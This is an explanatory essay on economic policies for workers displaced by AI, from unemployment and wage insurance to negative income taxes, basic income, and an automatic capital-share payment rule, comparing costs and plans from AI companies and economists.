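A public fund large enough to support everyone could take decades to build, while a person who loses a job to AI needs money within weeks. The policies that could fill the gap depend on how much human labour employers still want. If there are other jobs, governments can help people move into them. If there are permanently too few, governments can create jobs, spread the remaining hours among more workers or top up low incomes. Nearly everyone needs a full basic income or dividend only when little paid work remains. An economy might stop at any of these stages, and different occupations could reach them at different times.

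### While most people still work

Unemployment insurance is the easiest policy to expand, because the offices already exist and nobody has to prove that AI caused a layoff. In the United States it usually pays about half of a worker's former wage for 26 weeks, up to a cap, according to Dynan and colleagues. Someone who earned $40,000 a year would get about $10,000. A million more such claimants would cost about $10 billion, or $20 billion if the government paid them for a full year. By comparison, paying every adult $12,000 would cost $3.2 trillion.

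Unemployment insurance misses many gig workers, as well as graduates who have never had a job to lose. Six months of benefits is also short for someone who has to learn a new occupation. Longer benefits may delay people's return to work. In a study cited by Dynan and colleagues, Marinescu and Skandalis found that people search harder and accept lower wages as their benefits run out. But searching harder helps less when there are few jobs to find, and other research cited by Dynan and colleagues concludes that benefits should then be more generous. A sudden wave of claims could also overwhelm the offices that process them, as it did in the pandemic, when errors and fraud were common.

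Retraining has a mixed record, which may be why the United States spends less than a fifth as much on training and employment services, relative to GDP, as the average advanced economy. The best results come from programmes that screen applicants, train them for an industry that is hiring locally, and help them with problems outside the classroom. Katz and colleagues found that these programmes produce large, lasting increases in earnings. But the screening may exclude the people who find it hardest to change occupation.

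A new skill also has to stay useful long enough to repay the cost of learning it. A $10,000 course that raises pay by $3,000 a year takes more than three years to pay off. If a machine takes over the new job after two years, the extra pay falls $4,000 short of the cost. Benjamin Hyman, an economist at the New York Fed, studied American workers who received training and other support after losing their jobs to foreign trade. Their earnings rose, but the yearly gain had faded within a decade, possibly because technology kept changing what employers wanted. AI could make the gains from retraining fade faster.

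Anthropic's *Preparing for AI’s economic impact* (2025) describes a proposal by Abigail Ball and Oren Cass of the think tank American Compass to pay employers $10,000 a year for each formal trainee. A million trainees would cost $10 billion a year. Employers know which skills they need, so the subsidy should reduce the risk of training people for jobs that don't exist. But some of the money would go to companies that would have trained the same people anyway.

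Past disruptions give reasons to doubt that displaced workers will find comparable new jobs. Ten years after telephone companies replaced operators with mechanical switches, the former operators tended to be in worse-paid occupations or out of work. Many American towns hit by Chinese imports eventually regained all the jobs they had lost, but almost entirely because new people entered the local workforce. A government that tracked only total employment would have missed the lasting harm to the workers who were displaced.

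### Wage insurance

Wage insurance pays people who take a new job at lower pay. The United States used to offer it to workers aged 50 and over who had lost their jobs because of international trade. It paid half the difference between the old and new wage for up to two years, with a total limit of $10,000. Someone who went from a $40,000 job to a $30,000 one would get $5,000 a year, so their income before tax would be $35,000 for two years and $30,000 after that. Congress let the programme lapse, and people who lost their jobs after June 2022 cannot claim.

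Because of the age limit, economists could measure the effects by comparing workers just above and just below 50. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) found that eligible workers were more likely to have a job in the short run and earned more in total over the long run, mainly because they spent less time out of work. Liberty Street Economics' *Wage Insurance* (2024), a summary from the New York Fed, reports that the effect on employment came in the first two years after job loss. Cheng and Schaal (2026), in *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition*, put the increase in the probability of employment at 8 to 17 percent.

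The programme also paid for itself, even under what Hyman and colleagues call conservative assumptions. People who return to work sooner pay more tax and draw less in benefits, which can offset the cost of the payments. NBER's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* mentions the worry that people will settle for an unsuitable job and stay on low pay after the payments end. This doesn't seem to have been a serious problem, since an earlier study by the same economists found no notable difference in long-run earnings.

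These results are encouraging, but they come from a small programme in an economy with plenty of other jobs. In a town with few vacancies, an eligible worker who takes a job sooner may leave someone else without it. If millions of people had wage insurance, employers might also offer lower wages, knowing the government would cover part of the difference. Either effect would raise the net cost without showing up in a comparison of workers aged 49 and 51.

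A version for workers affected by AI would need a higher limit. A lawyer whose pay fell from $120,000 to $60,000 would lose $120,000 over two years, and a $10,000 payment would replace only a twelfth of that. Covering half of the loss would cost $60,000, and the lawyer would still earn more than many of the taxpayers funding it. Dynan and colleagues raise a related fairness problem, that the scheme would treat two people with the same job and pay differently because one used to earn more. They suggest presenting the scheme as insurance that workers fund through their own taxes.

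Officials would also struggle to tell who had lost a job because of AI. Dynan and colleagues suggest limiting payments to people affected by larger changes, using evidence such as mass layoffs or falling employment in the person's occupation. Wage insurance pays nothing to someone who can't find a job, so it stops working if demand for labour collapses.

Governments can also pay employers to keep workers. Under Germany's *Kurzarbeit* (short-time work), a company cuts hours instead of jobs and the state replaces part of the lost pay. Cheng and Schaal credit it with helping Germany become the only G7 economy to avoid rising unemployment in the 2008 financial crisis. Hogg reported that Dario Amodei has called for tax incentives with a similar aim. Such schemes suit a temporary slump, because the work comes back. If AI has taken over the work, the state has to keep paying or the layoffs happen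 later, although a delay of a year or two could still give people time to move.

### If demand for labour weakens permanently

The main options at this point differ enormously in cost. Most of the figures below are illustrative and use today's prices and incomes:

| Policy | Yearly cost | Who gets little or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Negative income tax that ends official poverty | About $800 billion | People whose income drops faster than officials can adjust the payments |
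| Abolishing payroll taxes | About $1.6 trillion in lost revenue | People without a job |
| Subsidy of $10 an hour for 30 million full-time workers | About $540 billion | People without a job |
| 10 million public jobs at $40,000 each | $400 billion, plus management and equipment | People who cannot do the work |
| Pensions for a million people who retire early | At least $22.5 billion | Young people who cannot do the jobs that open up |
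| Shorter working week | Little, unless the state replaces lost pay | People with no job to shorten |

The figure for the negative income tax is Widerquist and Rossbach's net estimate of 2.67 percent of GDP.

A negative income tax suits a gradual decline in wages well because its payments rise as earnings fall and shrink if wages recover, without a new law.

The revenue for a negative income tax does not adjust so easily. In the four-person example from the first section, the scheme paid $18,000 to the two lowest earners and collected the same amount from the person on $100,000. If a machine replaces the person on $40,000, payments rise to $30,000. If the lost $40,000 becomes profit for the top earner, a 30 percent tax on it raises $12,000 and the scheme still balances. But Dynan and colleagues expect the United States to collect 15 percent of AI's capital income. At that rate, the tax raises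 $6,000 and leaves a gap of $6,000. A negative income tax therefore depends on capital tax reform almost as much as a UBI does.

Abolishing payroll taxes would make workers roughly 15 percent cheaper to employ, according to Dynan and colleagues, who also mention limiting the cut to earnings below some threshold. If a worker costs $60,000 a year and a machine that can do the same job costs $55,000, abolishing the taxes lowers the worker's cost to $51,000 and saves the job. But if the machine's price falls by 20 percent a year, it will cost $44,000 after one year, and the company will automate anyway. The tax cut would then delay automation by at most a year and cost the government a great deal of revenue.

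A wage subsidy can go further than a tax cut because it can cover any part of a person's wage. It would have to cover another $7,000 to match the $44,000 machine. If the machine eventually costs $10,000, the subsidy would have to cover $41,000, and the government would mostly be paying for a person to do what a machine could do for much less. That may still be worthwhile in jobs where people value human contact. Cheng and Schaal suggest subsidising work such as teaching and elderly care, where having a person involved also benefits others.

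### Public jobs and shorter hours

A government can also hire people directly. In the 1930s, when American unemployment stayed above 14 percent for a decade, the Civilian Conservation Corps and the Works Progress Administration each employed about 3 million people, out of a labour force of about 50 million. The 10 million public jobs in the table would be 6 percent of today's labour force, the same share that loses work in Dynan and colleagues' most severe scenario. They doubt that public works would employ as many people now, because construction relies much more on skilled labour and machinery.

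They think care for children and elderly people is more promising. Some of it needs little training or equipment, it helps the person who receives it, and many people who will want care in the coming decades will be unable to afford it. Still, not everyone who loses an office job would be good at caring for a frail person. A large public programme could also take clients from private carers, and the jobs would become make-work if robots learned to do them well.

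Cheng and Schaal cite a South Korean programme that provided work for roughly 840,000 people over 60 in 2021. A scheme like this can reach people employers overlook, but offering a 45-year-old accountant work they would accept as a career is a different problem.

Shorter working weeks divide the remaining work among more people. If a company has 100 employees working 40 hours a week and its need for labour falls from 4,000 to 3,200 hours, it can lay off 20 of them or put everyone on 32 hours. If everyone moves to 32 hours at the same hourly pay, they each lose a fifth of their wages. If a law requires the same weekly pay for 32 hours, an hour of labour costs 25 percent more, which gives the company a reason to automate further. A basic income could make the pay cut easier to accept by replacing some of the lost wages.

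Earlier retirement works in a similar way. One purpose of Social Security in the 1930s was to persuade older people to leave their jobs to younger ones. Dynan and colleagues suggest that Congress could lower the age for a full pension and for Medicare, the health programme for older people. This would reverse decades of policy meant to make pensions cheaper, and it would be hard to undo if workers became scarce again, since people who had planned to stop at 65 would resent waiting until 67.

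Both policies assume that workers can do one another's jobs. When surgeons work fewer hours, hospitals need more surgeons, but this doesn't help an unemployed translator. The policies work best when AI slightly reduces the need for labour in almost every occupation, and worst when it eliminates some occupations and leaves the rest short of staff.

### If little paid work remains

As wages disappear, a negative income tax gradually becomes a UBI. If 95 percent of adults have no earnings, nearly all of them receive the full $12,000, and the tax office checks everyone's income only to exclude a small number of owners. The government could then pay the owners too and recover the money through taxes. A country that starts with a negative income tax therefore doesn't have to commit in advance to a universal payment.

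At today's output, $12,000 for every adult would still take about 11 percent of GDP, and it would leave some needs unmet. A disabled person may need far more than $12,000 in help, and an immigrant may not qualify for years. A dividend from a public fund would also depend on company profits. If a fund normally pays $12,000 a year and profits fall by a third for two years, recipients get $8,000 in each of those years unless the fund has kept a reserve.

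Governments could replace some of the cash with services. Universal basic services, as Trammell and Ho call them, would give everyone free access to essentials, possibly including food and housing. Cheng and Schaal point to Britain's National Health Service, Finland's free universities and Vienna's social housing as evidence that such services can work and keep political support.

Free services protect people from the price rises that worry critics of a cash payment. If the cost of a month of nursing care doubles, someone who pays for it out of a $12,000 income is in serious trouble. If the care is free, the state bears the higher cost instead, though it may respond with waiting lists or worse care. Services also suit some people better than others. A free flat in a city 300 miles from someone's family is worth less to them than its rent. Cash seems clearly better for food and clothing, because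 tastes differ and prices should fall. The case for direct provision is strongest for healthcare, and perhaps for housing in places where builders cannot add more.

Wage insurance and a basic income can also run together. Dynan and colleagues mention a proposal by Ioana Marinescu that combines help for people who lose their jobs with a UBI funded by a tax on the digital economy. The help for job losers addresses a sudden loss of salary, which a flat payment replaces poorly, while the UBI addresses a lasting shift of income from workers to owners.

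### Plans from AI companies and researchers

A Google DeepMind paper, *Economic Policy for AGI*, favours a phased strategy based on a negative income tax, with support for particular industries. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most or all mental tasks.) The paper covers 24 policies on work, welfare and taxation, under conditions ranging from mild disruption to an economy with essentially no human labour. It describes the strategy as "least regret", meaning it should turn out tolerably well however far automation goes.

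In the paper's automated evaluation, several AI agents assessed the policies, which makes it practical to compare many policies consistently under many conditions. But the assessments don't measure what the policies do, and AI agents trained on similar material may share the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent economists. A simpler argument for the paper's choice, a negative income tax, is that it costs little while wages are high and expands as they fall.

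In the essay *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026), both economists at Google DeepMind, evaluate eleven policies. They consider welfare and resilience, people's agency and democratic power, durability across scenarios, and feasibility. These aims can conflict. Unemployment insurance is easy to expand but does little for people who never find work, while giving everyone capital could increase people's power but would take far longer.

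Anthropic's framework and Cheng and Schaal's roadmap both set out stages:

| Stage | Anthropic | Cheng and Schaal |
|---|---|---|
| Early | About 5% unemployment: training grants, wage insurance, easier entry to licensed occupations, rewards for companies that keep staff, wider access to investment accounts | Near term: wage insurance, retraining, larger unemployment benefits, temporary public jobs, better data and payment systems |
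| Middle | About 10% unemployment: larger unemployment benefits, help for particular industries, relief for basic needs, incentives to slow layoffs | Medium term: higher taxes on consumption, very profitable companies or tokens, investment in AI industries, subsidies for socially valuable work |
| Late | Unprecedented unemployment: new taxes, possibly with a basic income, sovereign wealth funds or shares for citizens | Long term: public ownership of AI shares, cash dividends, free basic services, possibly funds shared between countries |

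One weakness of the scheme in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* is that unemployment may be a poor guide to how much work has disappeared. The forecasts in Karger and colleagues' survey suggest that millions of people could stop looking for work without the unemployment rate getting near 10 percent. Anthropic says governments should also watch labour-force participation, wages and labour's share of income, and those measures arguably deserve more weight than the headline thresholds give them.

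The two plans also differ on when to raise taxes. Cheng and Schaal want governments to start considering tax reform in the middle stage, before machines do most work. Anthropic lists new sources of tax revenue among its responses to unprecedented unemployment, though it says it is willing to help fund the responses it recommends. In an essay quoted by Knight, Amodei also suggests taxing "relevant companies" or capital gains at that stage. Cheng and Schaal's timing seems safer, because wage taxes bring in less as soon as people lose their jobs, and new taxes take years to design and collect.

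Knight reported that Sam Altman prefers shared ownership, through either public wealth funds or "universal basic compute". A fund that held many companies would provide a steadier income than a share of compute. If someone's share of the world's compute earns $1,000 a month and better chips halve the price of computing, that share then earns $500. The person would need a growing share to keep the same income, whereas a broad fund would also own some of the companies that gained from cheaper computing.

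### The companies' interest in these plans

All three companies sell the technology that might make the payments necessary, so they have reasons to prefer some policies over others. People promised future income may be less inclined to oppose automation now. Most early measures in Anthropic's framework help workers adjust, and few would slow the sale of AI. The framework also proposes letting existing government-backed investment accounts, which can hold only index funds, hold stakes in AI companies. That could give people a larger share of the gains, but it would also create more buyers for shares in companies like Anthropic.

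Some of their proposals do go against their interests. Anthropic said in 2025 that taxes on compute and tokens deserved serious study even though they would reduce its revenue and profit. Amodei has also argued that billionaires have a self-interested reason to support progressive taxation. Dynan and colleagues quote his warning that billionaires who refuse to back a well-designed tax will end up with one "designed by a mob".

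The companies have so far offered little money for this purpose. Anthropic has committed $200 million for research and trials and $150 million for fellowships. The combined $350 million would pay about 29,000 people $12,000 each for one year. The money could still help governments spend their own billions more wisely if it produced reliable evidence on questions such as whether wage insurance works for younger office workers.

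### What Germany, South Korea and Britain already have

Germany, South Korea and Britain already have programs that could help an economy move from wages to transfers. Germany's short-time work could slow layoffs early in a transition. South Korea's jobs program for older people shows that a government can employ hundreds of thousands of people whom companies might not hire. In October 2025, South Korea also chose the first rural counties for a two-year basic income trial that pays residents 150,000 won (roughly $100) a month. In Britain, people who lose their jobs to automation keep their medical care because the health service covers them whether or not they work.

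None of the three pays a national basic income. Britain imports much of its AI, and Anthropic describes a proposal for an "AI Bond" that would invest in AI and spread the returns around the country. The Centre for British Progress published the proposal, which came from three researchers and is not government policy.

### A rule that starts payments automatically

Instead of waiting for a crisis and then arguing about what to do, a legislature could pass a rule that begins to pay only if automation moves income from workers to owners. Here is an illustrative version. Each year the public receives 20 percent of all capital income above 40 percent of GDP, and the government divides it equally among adults:

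payment as a share of GDP = 20% × (capital share − 40%)

With 270 million American adults and a GDP of $30 trillion, the rule gives the following:

| Capital share | Public receives | Per adult at today's GDP | Per adult if GDP has doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% of GDP | $0 | $0 |
| 50% | 2% of GDP | $2,200 | $4,400 |
| 60% | 4% of GDP | $4,400 | $8,900 |
| 80% | 8% of GDP | $8,900 | $17,800 |

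The tax and the payments are both modest. When capital receives 60 percent of GDP, raising 4 percent of GDP requires an extra tax of 6.7 percent on capital income. At a capital share of 80 percent, the extra tax is 10 percent. At today's GDP, the rule would pay each adult $12,000 only once capital received 94 percent of all income. If GDP doubled, it would pay that much at a capital share of about 67 percent.

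A universal payment is also an inefficient way to help a minority who lose their jobs. In Korinek and colleagues' most extreme scenario, capital's share reaches 55 percent by 2030 and GDP is 32 percent higher than without AI. Applied to today's economy, those figures would provide $1.2 trillion, or about $4,400 for each adult. Divided among 17 million displaced workers instead, the same sum would provide about $70,000 each. The early payments might therefore do more good as wage insurance or unemployment benefits, with an equal dividend only after most people had lost their wages.

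The rule would also need an exact definition of capital income. If capital's share is 43 percent, as ITIF's figures imply, the rule would already pay about $670 per adult. It would pay more if statisticians counted everything that self-employed people earn as capital income. But after depreciation is subtracted, capital's share is 10 to 30 percent in most OECD countries, according to Bastani and Waldenström, and the rule would pay nothing. Because AI chips lose value quickly, a good rule would probably use income after depreciation, with a lower threshold. It would probably also require one method of measurement, so that a later government couldn't change the payments by changing the statistics.

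### Choosing the trigger

The capital share can respond too slowly or in the wrong direction. In many recessions profits fall faster than wages, so the rule would cut payments just as people needed them. Averaging the share over three years would help, but it would delay the full payment. If capital's share jumped from 40 to 60 percent in one year, each adult would get about $1,500 in the first year, $3,000 in the second and the full $4,400 in the third.

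In *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future*, Mills (2025) instead proposes an index of job disruption. If the index rose far enough, it would trigger a tax on corporate equity, which extends Altman's 2021 idea. The index would respond sooner to layoffs, but an ordinary recession would also trigger the tax. Share prices usually fall in a recession, so the tax would raise less than planned. It might work better to base payments on employment and taxes on the capital share, with the government borrowing to cover the difference for a few years.

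A gradual rule is also safer than one that switches on all at once. Under the illustrative rule, an error of one percentage point in measuring the capital share changes the yearly payment by about $220. If the rule paid nothing below a capital share of 60 percent and the full $4,400 above it, a small revision to the national accounts could create or cancel a $1.2 trillion programme.

Voters may find such a rule easier to accept than an immediate UBI, because it costs them little or nothing while most income still comes from work. Owners might agree to it as insurance against a worse tax later. But a rule that nobody has yet benefited from has few defenders, and a legislature could repeal it in the year it first became expensive. Alaska's politicians stopped following their dividend formula even though residents had received dividends for more than three decades.

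### The case for waiting

Governments could also wait until the effects of AI are clearer. Dynan and colleagues consider this approach alongside early action. Unemployment is still low, and nobody knows which jobs will last. Retraining a million people for an occupation that AI then automates would waste billions of dollars, and scrapping payroll taxes to prevent job losses that might never come would weaken Social Security. Waiting would also give trials time to finish.

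Waiting is more valuable when a policy is hard to undo. Longer unemployment benefits can expire on a fixed date, as they often have after recessions, and payments under a negative income tax shrink when wages recover. A government cannot easily take back shares it has given to people, so it has more reason to be sure before it distributes them. But distributing shares is also the slowest of these policies to have an effect. Cheng and Schaal cite David Autor and Neil Thompson's view that experiments with universal basic capital should begin now, because even an ambitious programme would need several decades to spread ownership widely.

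A government that waits for clear evidence of mass layoffs may also have to design new taxes and payment systems during a recession, when its revenue is falling. Cheng and Schaal mention research suggesting that up to 90 percent of job losses from automation happen in the first year of a recession, perhaps because companies postpone painful changes until their sales fall.

Much of the preparation is cheap. Governments can improve their labour statistics, modernise unemployment offices and ensure they can send money to every adult, all of which would also be useful in an ordinary recession. They can also start small programmes that can be expanded quickly. A proposal by Suchet Mittal and Sam Manning, described by Anthropic, would give workers displaced by automation the kind of help the United States used to offer people who lost their jobs to trade, starting at about $700 million a year.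 That would pay $12,000 each to only 58,000 people, but the programme would already have trained staff and working software if Congress suddenly had to make it a hundred times larger.
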